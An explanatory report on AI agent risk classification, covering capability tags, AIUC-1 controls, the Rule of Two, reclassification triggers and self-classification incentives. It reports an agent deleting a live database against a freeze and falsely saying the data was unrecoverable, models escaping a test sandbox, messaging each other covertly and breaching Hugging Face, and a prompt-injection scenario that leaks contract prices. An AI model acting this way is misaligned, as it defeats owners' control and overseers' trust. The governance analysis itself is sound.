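Khoo and colleagues' two hypothetical agents can be used to estimate how many risks developers would overlook if they failed to tag some of an agent's capabilities. The Vibe Coder builds web applications and has seven capabilities. The Researcher has only three of them: planning, natural language communication and internet access. If the Vibe Coder's developers copied the Researcher's form and declared only those three, the published totals suggest that the number of applicable risks would fall from 48 to 38.

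The register that Khoo and colleagues print supports a loss of nine risks. The Researcher has 28 applicable risks and the Vibe Coder has 37, if both counts include six risks of generated content. The paper's appendix scores those six for the Researcher, although the register lists them under a capability the Researcher lacks. Without them, the totals are 22 and 31, and the difference is still nine. The tenth may come from the longer, earlier register that the examples probably used, since GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* has 46 risks, like the printed one.

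| Capability left off the form | Risks that disappear | A control that disappears with them | Closest control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Choosing or using the wrong tool | Human confirmation before irreversible tool actions | Human approval of high-impact actions |
| Code execution | Poor code; vulnerable or malicious code | Running generated code only in isolation, with network access off by default | Minimum permissions for each agent |
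| File and data management | Deleted data; overloaded databases; exposed sensitive data; hidden instructions in files | Keeping old versions so that staff can recover deleted files | Human approval of high-impact actions; filters for hidden instructions |
| System management | Wrong settings; overloaded systems | Limits on what the agent can change | Minimum permissions for each agent |

The number of missing controls is less certain, because the register appears to list many controls one row away from the risks they address. Judging by the text of each control, 24 of the 88 address only these nine risks, so at most 24 would be missing. Of those 24, 17 are cardinal controls, which teams must adopt exactly as written. The real gap would probably be smaller, because teams need controls only for risks that score above their thresholds.

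Some of the remaining controls would help, though none would restore a deleted database. The register lists human approval of high-impact actions as a response to weaknesses in the model itself, which apply to every agent, and to faulty plans, which apply here because the team did declare planning. The Vibe Coder's team would have to require approval for deleting a database only if it scored at least one of these risks as relevant and counted the deletion as a high-impact action. The team would have to decide for itself that the deletion was high-impact, whereas the missing control explicitly covers destructive changes to databases, tables and files.

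Unlike a low score, a missed tag also leaves a reviewer no reasoning to challenge. The team behind GovTech's fact-checking system gave data deletion the lowest scores because the system could only read its databases, and a reviewer can dispute that. The Vibe Coder's team would never have reached the question, so its form would contain no explanation.

### A coding agent certified as a text generator

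The same mistake is possible under AIUC-1. Program code is text, so a company might tag its coding agent for text generation alone. The company would then skip the two requirements that AIUC added in July 2026 for agents that generate code: A008, on passwords and access keys, and B010, on the security of the code. Together they contain 11 controls, six worded as things a company should do and five as things it may do.

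Other requirements partly overlap with the six "should" controls. The table compares each control with the nearest requirement that the agent might still have to meet.

| What the missing control addresses | Closest remaining requirement | What that requirement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys that users paste into a prompt | A006, leaks of personal data | An access key is usually not personal data |
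| Secrets written into generated code | A004, leaks of confidential information | Detecting such information in outputs is optional |
| Safe storage of users' credentials | B006, unauthorised actions | Restricting the credentials available to code that an agent runs is optional |
| Common security flaws in generated web code | C006, security flaws in outputs | The controls make an answer safe to display, not a program safe to run |
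| Weak logins and permission checks in generated code | C002, testing before release | The tests cover the agent, not each program it later writes |
| Abandoned or fake software packages | C002, testing before release | The optional scan covers the agent's own components |

The table assumes that these requirements apply to text generators. That is least certain for B006, which concerns actions.

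C006 is the closest match because it requires safeguards against security vulnerabilities in outputs. A strict auditor might read that to include generated programs. But AIUC's examples of how to meet it are removing malicious content from an answer, blocking unsafe links and displaying material securely. A company could do all of this and still deliver an application that lets strangers read its database.

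Two other requirements could close the gap completely, but only if the company has defined insecure code as a high-risk output for its agent. C005 requires safeguards against the high-risk outputs a company has defined, and C012 requires outside experts to test for them every three months. AIUC asks companies to base these definitions on their system's capabilities, so a company that overlooked code generation when choosing tags is likely to overlook it again here.

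The gap would be larger for an agent that also puts its programs online. Because such an agent acts as well as writes, it should have the automation tag, which adds outside tests of its tool calls under D004. Tagging it for text alone would also leave out D004's three controls, bringing the total missing to at least 14.

### When every tag is right

Correct tags can also leave a gap. ARC and AIUC-1 both look up each tag separately and combine the results, so for an agent with capabilities *a* and *b*:

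controls(*a* and *b*) = controls(*a*) ∪ controls(*b*)

The symbol ∪ means everything on either list. The formula is correct only if combining the two capabilities creates no danger that neither creates alone.

Suppose a company lets the Researcher read a folder of confidential contracts. The file and data management tag adds controls on deletion and sensitive data, and the internet tag adds filters for hidden instructions. The agent then opens a web page containing an instruction to find the prices in the contracts and include them in its next request to the attacker's site. This attack works only if the agent can both browse the web and read the contracts. Neither tag's list contains a control designed for that combination, such as cutting off web access for the rest of a session once the agent has opened a contract.

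Khoo and colleagues call these "combinatorial risks" and leave them to the final review, where reviewers could face hundreds of combinations. Thirteen capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. At 15 minutes each, a governance team would need about 91 hours to consider them all once. A single agent has fewer combinations. The Researcher's three capabilities form three pairs, while the Vibe Coder's seven form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. If the Vibe Coder's developers declared only the Researcher's capabilities, they would hide 18 pairs from the reviewers as well as the nine individual risks.

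Most of these combinations are harmless or add little. Reviewers need a short rule that picks out the few dangerous ones, and two such rules appeared in 2025.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a combination of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three may be able to make it send the private data out, because language models cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in the material they read. Filters catch many attacks, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Willison therefore advises people to remove at least one of the three properties.

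Meta turned this idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete records or redirect a payment. The table applies the rule to agents from earlier examples.

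| Agent | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive systems or data | Changes things or communicates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Researcher | Yes: web pages | No | Yes: web requests | May run unsupervised |
| The Researcher with the contracts folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| The retailer's assistant with its refund tool | Yes: customers' messages | Yes: customer accounts | Yes: refunds | Needs supervision |
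| The sales agent as its inventory describes it | Yes: text that customers wrote | Yes: sales records | No | May run unsupervised |
| The sales agent as it is | Yes | Yes | Yes: outside servers | Needs supervision |
| A coding agent that takes instructions only from its owner and works on a live database | No | Yes | Yes | May run unsupervised |

Both rules are easier to apply than a list of 78 pairs, but neither can be applied directly from capability tags. ARC's internet access tag covers both a way for untrusted text to come in and a way for private data to go out, since a web request can carry information. An agent can therefore have all three of Willison's properties with only two ARC tags. The rules also depend on an accurate description of the agent. The sales agent's inventory omits the route to outside servers, so the agent appears to have two properties when it has three, and it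 passes the rule.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to a diagram that labelled every combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things could do harm even without access to private data. Meta's side replied that the rule's second property covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can make changes only where they do little damage, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply answers the objection but makes the rule depend on someone's judgement of which systems matter.

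A more practical complaint is that many useful agents need all three properties. An email assistant reads strangers' messages, has access to private correspondence and sends replies. Under Meta's rule, a person must approve its actions, but people who face many requests often approve them without much thought. Safety may then depend on an inattentive approver. Willison's advice to remove a property avoids this problem but makes the assistant less useful.

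Both rules address only attacks, but as the last row of the table shows, a coding agent can also delete its owner's database by mistake. A company that relied on the Rule of Two alone would let that agent run unsupervised.

### Deciding doubtful cases

Assessors often can't tell whether an agent has a capability. Assigning the tag anyway may impose controls for nothing, and leaving it off may create a gap. A simple rule compares the two costs. Classify upward if:

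*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent has the capability, *L* is the expected loss from the missing controls if it does, and *C* is the cost of the extra controls. *L* counts only the harm that the controls would prevent, since some harm would happen even with them.

For the sales agent, suppose there is a 10% chance that the code tool can reach outside servers. If it can, the company expects a 20% chance of a leak each year without the extra controls and a 4% chance with them. A leak would cost $500,000. The expected loss from the missing controls is then:

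*L* = (20% − 4%) × $500,000 = $80,000 a year

Multiplying by the 10% chance gives $8,000. If the controls cost $5,000 a year, the company should assign the tag. It should do so whenever the chance exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, which is 6.25% here. The table adds two other invented cases.

| Doubtful question | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the sales agent reach outside servers? | 10% | $80,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | Classify upward |
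| Can a meeting-room agent cancel other people's bookings? | 30% | $2,000 | $600 | $5,000 | Keep the lower category |
| Can a model help a novice make a biological weapon? | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | $20 million | Classify upward |

For the meeting-room agent, the controls would not be worth having even if the capability were certain, because they cost more than the loss they would prevent. The requirement is too strict for such a minor action. For the model, even a 0.2% chance that it has the capability would justify the stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI followed this reasoning when they decided to safeguard models because they could not rule out that the models were dangerous.

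An assessor can also have the sales agent tested. Suppose the test costs $1,000 and always gives the right answer. The company pays for the test and then has a 10% chance of needing the $5,000 controls, so its expected cost is $1,500. That is much less than $5,000 for assigning the tag without a test or $8,000 for leaving it off.

Real tests miss things. If an agent manages an action on 5% of attempts, 20 attempts will miss it 36% of the time and ten attempts will miss it 60% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the expected cost of relying on each test is:

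20 attempts: $1,000 + 10% × (64% × $5,000 + 36% × $80,000) = $4,200

10 attempts: $1,000 + 10% × (40% × $5,000 + 60% × $80,000) = $6,000

The longer test is still slightly cheaper than assigning the tag without testing. The shorter test wouldn't save money even at the same price, because the company would too often trust a false result.

The rule has weaknesses that can be easy to miss in the arithmetic. The estimate of *p* usually comes from people who would prefer a low number. Much of *L* may fall on customers or strangers, and a company that counts only its own losses will put too many agents in too low a category. An average is also a poor guide to a disaster that would destroy the company, so a cautious company would also set a maximum acceptable loss. Extreme harms create the opposite problem, because a large enough *L* justifies stronger safeguards at almost any probability. The rule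 then puts every model in the top category unless someone can give evidence that *p* is very low.

### What over-classification costs

AWS warns that applying the same controls to every system often leads to "unnecessary friction or unaddressed risk". The friction should be counted in *C*, and it is easy to underestimate because part of it falls on other agents.

Suppose one employee can properly read 40 approval requests a day, and the company's dangerous agents send 30. To be safe, the company also puts several harmless agents in the category that requires approval, and they send another 90. The employee can now read only a third of the 120 requests. If the dangerous requests look no different from the rest, about 20 of the 30 will go through unread, whereas the employee could have read all of them before the harmless agents were added.

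Some surplus controls add little work because they apply only when an agent does a particular thing. If a team wrongly tags the Researcher for code execution, it must run all generated code in isolation. The Researcher generates no code, so it meets this requirement automatically, and the team loses an hour on paperwork. By contrast, AIUC-1's outside tests of tool calls are due every three months however little the agent does, and an approval step interrupts an agent each time it acts. Assessors can therefore be generous with tags whose controls apply only when the agent uses the capability, but they should be more careful with tags or levels that bring recurring tests or approvals.

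### Replit's deleted database

An accident can happen because the agent's category was wrong or because a control failed even though the category was right. To tell which, an investigator can ask whether the agent's record included the action that caused the harm, whether the assigned category required a control against that action, and whether the control was in place and worked. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the problem is probably in the category or the scheme, whereas if only the last answer is no, it is probably in the control.

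Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

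The agent's capabilities were already known. Running code and changing databases were the product's main functions, so under ARC the agent would have had the code execution and file and data management tags from the start. The register lists deletion as a risk of file and data management. It recommends human approval before destructive changes and requires a way to recover earlier versions. Replit had a way to restore the data, but it had no software that made the agent wait for approval, since the freeze was only an instruction to the model.

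Lemkin believed that the freeze had reduced the agent to an adviser, but it could still act alone. Grading its autonomy by its instructions instead of its permissions would therefore have understated its level. The Vibe Coder's score of 3 for the impact of deletion assumed an application still in staging. Lemkin's database was live, so the same agent deserved a higher score.

Replit's response fits this diagnosis. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Both changes use software to enforce a limit that had existed only in words. The main failure was therefore a missing control on an agent whose capabilities were plain to everyone. Khoo and colleagues regard such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

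### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is harder to assign to one cause. Hugging Face reported a security incident in July 2026. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused the incident while OpenAI was testing their cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

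According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that only OpenAI staff could use, and the research model was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and from its own infrastructure, with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The models got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

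The isolation that failed was both a control and OpenAI's basis for classifying the models as unable to reach outsiders. That classification was valid only while the barrier held, and the test was meant to measure how well the models could get past barriers. Internet access was therefore among their true action capabilities but missing from the assigned ones. For most agents, an assessor can list the available actions by examining tools and permissions. A model with strong hacking skills may be able to add to that list, so the list also depends on the model's own ability.

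OpenAI had some evidence that its description of the agents was incomplete. In May, about two months before the intrusion, the agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to exchange messages with one another, so a record that described them as isolated from each other was already wrong. In early July, they compromised the same system and caused an outage.

Missing controls made the failure worse. OpenAI states that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe, but those guardrails did not cover these tests. OpenAI had in effect sorted its agents by stage, with one set of controls for agents that customers use and another, without this monitoring, for agents under evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of the incident.

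OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model would perform without refusals if it refuses every dangerous request. That reason applies to controls that change what the model does, but much less to outside monitoring, which would have left the test results largely intact. OpenAI has no incentive to play down its production guardrails, so its claim that they would have worked deserves some caution. To address both problems, the company plans to strengthen the isolation and test it regularly, and to extend monitoring and oversight across its research. It also concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent, so that one failure doesn't disable the rest.

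The decision rule supports the same conclusion. Developers test a model's hacking skill because they don't yet know whether it can escape. The chance *p* is well above zero, the possible loss includes damage to other companies, and OpenAI already had the monitoring tools. An unclassified model with its safeguards off should therefore have been in the strictest monitoring category until the results were in.

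The incident has also affected the debate about where binding rules should begin. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, head of TalentiFi-X, argues that India should keep rules for models voluntary and make them binding once companies deploy a system in areas such as hiring and credit. Mangalwedhe would change this if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models. The exception matters because a rule that took effect only at deployment would not have covered either of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

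## Reclassifying agents that change

An agent's category can become wrong within weeks of its approval, because companies keep changing agents after approving them. Some of these changes are less obvious than adding a tool. If the retailer gives its assistant write access to a database it could previously only read, the list of tools stays the same, but the assistant can now alter customers' records. If the assistant starts passing work to a finance agent, it can cause payments to be made without having a payment tool itself.

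If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, one customer can plant a false instruction that affects what it tells the next. ARC covers memory in its baseline and has no capability tag for it, so adding memory would not change the assistant's tags. The retailer would notice the added risk only if it scored the baseline risks again.

The possible loss can rise even when the agent stays the same. If the retailer begins using the assistant for wholesale customers, whose refunds run to thousands of dollars, a mistake could lose more money even though the model, tools and permissions haven't changed. Other agents start outside the classification scheme because an employee built them for personal use. The World Economic Forum advises companies to bring such an agent into the formal process once it interacts with company systems, works across teams or does anything with significant consequences.

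### Changes that a supplier makes

A deployer can require approval for changes its own staff make, but suppliers' changes may arrive without any action by the deployer. A supplier can update the model behind an unchanged product name, adjust its safety filters or add functions to a connector. For example, when Anthropic switched the default in Claude Code to automated review, it reduced the role of human approval for customers who kept the new default, although they had installed nothing. Anthropic announced that change, but a deployer may discover others only when its agent starts behaving differently.

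Deployers can protect themselves by fixing the model version, if the supplier allows it, and by using a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes. AIUC thinks financial institutions should collect evidence of suppliers' duties to give notice when a deployment is risky, and it wants authorities and industry to work towards consistent notices. Under E006, the corresponding requirement in AIUC's own standard, companies must check model suppliers' data handling, protection of personal data, security and compliance, but E006 does not mention notice of changes.

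### Material changes and the operating envelope

In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed defining a change as *material* if it could reasonably alter the importance or risk of an AI use, the effectiveness of a control, the limits within which the company approved the use, or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. AIUC listed ten groups of such changes. The examples in the table apply them to the retailer's assistant.

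| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The model, its version or provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The supplier replaces the model |
| Prompts, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | A new instruction tells the assistant to be generous with complaints |
| Data sources, rights, sensitivity or distribution | The assistant gets access to payment histories |
| Tools, connected systems, code execution or outside communications | The retailer adds the refund tool |
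| Identities, credentials, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises from $50 to $500 |
| Memory, autonomy, planning, delegation or interaction between agents | The assistant starts to remember customers |
| Monitoring, logging, incident response, recovery or human oversight | A clerk stops approving refunds |
| Hosting, environment, supply chain or critical suppliers | The retailer moves to another cloud provider |
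| Scale, location, customers, business line or intended use | The assistant starts serving wholesale customers |
| Threats, incidents, performance or newly identified capabilities | Customers share a trick for getting refunds |

In the last group of cases, the agent stays the same but the company learns something new about it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer that found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A company that discovers something like this after approval should reconsider the agent's category, even if nobody has changed its settings.

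AIUC pairs the list with an *operating envelope*, the set of goals, tasks, users, data, tools, actions, limits and conditions within which a company has approved an agent to work. The envelope for the retailer's original assistant might allow it to answer retail customers' questions about orders and to read their accounts but not change them. After a material change inside the envelope, such as an update to the model, the retailer would reassess the affected parts. Before expanding the assistant's use beyond the envelope, for example by adding the refund tool, the retailer would have to decide again whether to deploy it.

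The protection depends on how broadly the company defines the envelope. If the retailer had approved the assistant for "customer service with any tool the IT department provides", the envelope would have covered the refund tool. If the envelope specified every sentence of the prompt, the company would have to reapprove the assistant each time someone corrected a typo.

Companies also need to compare each change with the configuration they approved, not just the previous version, because small changes can add up. Ten successive increases of 10% would raise a $50 refund limit to about $130. The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile makes this comparison possible because the company records the agent's version, configuration and authority at launch and links its test results to them. For each important change, the company creates a new version of the profile that states which sections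 changed and why. When a company retires an agent, it must revoke the agent's credentials and tool access so that automated actions don't continue without an owner.

### What the Financial Stability Board adopted

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared as a consultation draft on 10 June. AIUC acknowledged that the draft already called for reassessment at intervals and after particular events, and for monitoring suppliers' updates. AIUC wanted the Board to also define material change and link it to reassessment of the affected parts.

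The Board published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT, the report contains 12 voluntary practices, including assessing an AI application's risks before deployment and throughout its use. The Board also added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek human approval.

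Neither account mentions a list of material changes or an operating envelope, but both are short, and the full report may contain similar wording. The approval triggers in the Reuters story determine when an agent must ask a person about an action, whereas AIUC's triggers determine when people must review the agent again. A retailer that believes its assistant can't make payments has no reason to set an approval trigger for payments, so the Board's advice would not help it discover that the assistant's category is out of date.

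### Fixed intervals and event triggers

AIUC-1 combines scheduled reviews with reviews after particular changes. Limebear reports that a certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year. In the July 2026 text, E004 requires the company to document which changes need formal review and who is accountable for each. Under C002, the company must test the system internally before those changes go live. But the company writes the list of changes itself, so AIUC's standard is less definite here than its proposal to the Board.

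Scheduled reviews find changes late. If changes happen at random times and only the next review can find them:

average delay = interval between reviews ÷ 2

Quarterly reviews find a change after about 46 days on average, and yearly reviews after about six months. An event trigger can reduce the delay to zero, but only for changes that someone reports or software detects. If triggers catch 80% of changes immediately and quarterly reviews find the rest, the average delay is 20% × 46 days, or about nine days. A company with good triggers still benefits from scheduled reviews, because they find changes that everyone forgot to report.

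Developers of frontier models have used both methods too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company plans to revise, relies on events. It requires a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how it makes a model available, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also had a time limit, requiring the company to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computation, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. These rules cover the developer's own models and releases, so a retailer that connects a refund tool would not trigger them.

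The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the provider of a hiring agent replaces its model and the new one ranks applicants less accurately, the change probably qualifies, unless the first assessment covered the replacement. Providers can therefore plan routine updates without repeating the assessment, but they also have a reason to describe planned changes as broadly as an assessor will accept.

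Most of these duties start in December 2027. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so some providers may postpone improvements, including safety improvements.

The Act has a separate test for companies that modify general-purpose models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed an indicative criterion, under which a company becomes the provider of a modified model if:

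training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Companies can calculate whether they meet the one-third rule, but the rule measures how much compute a change used rather than how dangerous the change is. If another company gave the 5 × 10^24 FLOP model from the earlier example its extra 10^24 FLOP of hacking training, that training would use only 20% of the original compute, so the company would not become the provider under this criterion.

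### The refund assistant from January to April

The rules give very different results for the same sequence of changes. Suppose the retailer approves its assistant as a text-only system on 15 January 2027, connects the refund tool on 1 March and has its quarterly test on 15 April. From 1 March, the assistant needs the four safeguards in AIUC's refund example: tool restrictions, transaction limits, a log of tool calls and an outside test. Human approval of refunds is optional in that example. The table assumes that the retailer has none of the four safeguards and, on the day it finds the mistake, either installs them or switches off the refund tool.

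| Rule | When someone must reconsider the category | Time without the four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's proposed triggers and operating envelope | Before 1 March, because the tool is outside the envelope | None |
| World Economic Forum's profile | Before 1 March, because the agent's authority changes | None |
| AIUC-1, if the retailer listed new tools under E004 | Before 1 March | None |
| AIUC-1, if it did not, but the quarterly test includes a new inventory | 15 April | 45 days |
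| AIUC-1, if the quarterly test repeats January's scope | The yearly audit on 15 January 2028 | 320 days |
| AI Act's rule on substantial modification | Never, because issuing refunds is not a listed high-risk use | No limit |
| The Commission's one-third rule | Never, because adding a tool involves no training | No limit |

The difference between 45 and 320 days depends on whether the tester looks for new capabilities. Without the automation tag, January's list does not include the outside test of tool calls. A tester who repeats that list will check for harmful and invented answers, and the assistant may pass. The tester might find the refund tool by chance, but the retailer shouldn't rely on that. Each scheduled test should start with a fresh inventory of tools and permissions.

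The delay can also be longer than the table suggests. An AIUC-1 assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. If the retailer found the mistake on 15 April but left the refund tool running without the safeguards until a full new assessment ended, the 45 days would become 73 to 101. At 200 refunds a day, the assistant would issue 9,000 refunds in 45 days and as many as 20,200 in 101. Switching off the tool during the assessment avoids most of the extra refunds, and customers can still ask the assistant about their orders.

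### Detecting changes automatically

A company can use software to detect changes, so that event triggers depend less on people's memory. When the retailer approves the assistant, the software saves a record of its model version, prompts, tools, permissions and limits. It compares the running system with that record at regular intervals and before each new release. If it finds a difference, it can alert the agent's owner or block the new function until someone approves it. Such a check would have stopped the refund tool on 1 March, before the first customer used it.

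AIUC suggests that an assurance record should show whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. It treats machine-readable records as optional. If the retailer connected a machine-readable record to its access controls, a status of "due for reassessment" could automatically remove the assistant's permission to pay until a reviewer finished the reassessment.

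Software of this kind sees only the settings it can read. It may miss:

- a connector that keeps its name while the supplier adds a function for issuing refunds
- a new model that the supplier serves under the old version name
- a higher payment limit that someone sets in the payment service and not in the agent's own configuration
- another agent, to which the assistant passes work, that gains a new tool
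- a department that starts using the assistant for a different job
- a clerk who still approves every refund but no longer reads the requests

Monitoring behaviour catches some of these changes. The World Economic Forum recommends repeating the original tests at set intervals and comparing the results to notice when a model's performance has shifted. It also recommends watching for unusual tool use, accumulation of data or credentials, and behaviour that persists after a reset. These signs appear only after the agent starts acting differently, and a rare action may not appear for months. Comparing settings can stop a new tool before its first use, so behavioural monitoring works better as a supplement to that comparison than as a replacement.

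Neither method can determine whether a change matters. A one-word edit to the prompt could correct a spelling mistake or turn "never" into "always". The software can send edits to a reviewer, but a reviewer who receives every edit may soon approve them as carelessly as users approve their coding agents' requests.

### The cost of constant reassessment

A reasonable objection to event triggers is that agents change too often for anyone to reassess them each time. Suppose the retailer makes 40 changes a year and a full assessment takes 30 staff hours. Doing one after every change would take 1,200 hours, more than half of one employee's working year, for a single agent. The retailer would probably save up changes or stop reporting them, which would make the classification less accurate.

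AIUC replies that a company usually needs to reassess only what a change affects. The company traces the change to the risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals that depend on it. This advice is a little more credible because AIUC sells assessments and could have recommended full ones. The invented figures below illustrate how much work it could save.

| Type of change | Changes a year | Hours for each | Total hours |
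|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as a corrected greeting | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Material but inside the envelope | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Outside the envelope | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| **All changes** | **40** | | **115** |

The total is less than a tenth of the 1,200 hours. A company can also spend less time on agents that can do little damage. DIGIT notes that the Financial Stability Board allows lighter approaches for low-risk applications and small organisations.

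AIUC accepts this reply only if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is harder to show when a change makes existing parts more dangerous. The assistant already read strangers' messages and customers' accounts. Once it can also pay refunds, a hidden instruction in a message can cost the retailer money, so the retailer has to retest how the assistant handles messages, even though nobody changed that part.

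Replacing the model requires the most retesting. The retailer has to repeat almost every test of the assistant's behaviour, including those for invented answers, resistance to manipulation and requests outside its job, because the results depend on the model. It can avoid some of this retesting by enforcing the important limits outside the model. A refund limit in the payment software still rejects a $1,000 refund whichever model requests it, so the retailer needs only a quick check that the limit is still connected. If the limit were only an instruction in the prompt, the retailer would have to test it again with every new model.

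## Who assigns the category and who checks it

In most schemes, the company that builds or uses an agent also classifies it. This is true of ARC's capability tags, the scope of an AIUC-1 certificate, the thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, and the high-risk exemptions in the EU's AI Act. A company may choose the wrong category by mistake, as when a retailer forgets to reclassify its refund assistant, but it can also profit from a wrong category.

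### Why companies classify their own agents

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and the correct category would cost it $200,000 a year in tests, audits and staff. A lighter category saves the vendor that money, while much of the harm from the missing controls falls on its customers. The vendor can get the lighter category without lying, either by settling each doubtful question in its own favour or by drawing the system's boundary to exclude the payment service. A narrow boundary is hard to challenge because every statement on the form may be true.

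A penalty removes the gain only if it is large enough to make up for the chance that nobody notices:

penalty > saving ÷ chance of discovery

If the vendor has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $4 million.

Self-classification has two advantages over outside approval, which are knowledge and speed. The vendor's engineers know which account the agent's code runs under and what they changed yesterday, and an outsider would have to learn this from them. Outside approval would also be slow. The retailer in the earlier example makes ten material changes to its assistant each year, so if a regulator took two weeks to classify each one, the retailer would wait 20 weeks a year. Companies also have some reason to classify accurately when the losses are their own, as when the retailer's assistant pays refunds it shouldn't, though that reason is weakest when the harm falls on strangers.

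### Tesla and California's rules for autonomous vehicles

Carmakers have classified their own driving software for years, using a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving in at least some circumstances.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has special rules for companies that test autonomous vehicles. To comply, Waymo, Zoox and others used professionally trained test drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). They also reported every crash and every "disengagement", when the system failed or a person had to take over.

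Tesla did none of this for Full Self-Driving, its software for city streets, because it described the software as Level 2. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that in November 2020 Tesla told the DMV the test version couldn't respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or bad weather. In December, Tesla added that the software would still be Level 2 after its full release. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly predicting Level 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere.

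The California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021) shows how officials handled the contradiction. On a half-hour call on 9 March 2021, they asked Tesla about Musk's prediction. CJ Moore of Tesla replied that it did not match engineering reality, and that the car would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to move above Level 2. In April, the DMV wrote to Tesla that it had noted the company's Level 2 description, "notwithstanding other public messaging", and its promise to seek a permit if it developed Level 3 features. Tesla therefore decided both the category and when it would have to change. The released records mention no DMV test of the software, although the agency withheld its internal discussions.

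Tesla also said on the call that it tracked failures and deactivations, which Moore called "disengagements", so it was already collecting the kind of data its competitors had to report. If California had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads, including those that happened under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

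In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the testing rules did apply. He distinguished a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Full Self-Driving was functionally Level 2 but aspirationally an automated driving system. Every unfinished automated car needs a human driver during tests, so rules that exempted cars for needing one would cover no tests with a driver. Later editions of SAE's standard also state that needing a driver in road tests does not make a system driver assistance. The edition in California's regulations lacked that statement, however, and Smith conceded that Tesla's customers were on the road mainly to get somewhere.

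By Smith's reasoning, an agent that needs a clerk's approval to make payments should still have the payments tag, because the clerk, like the driver, is a control on a capability the system already has.

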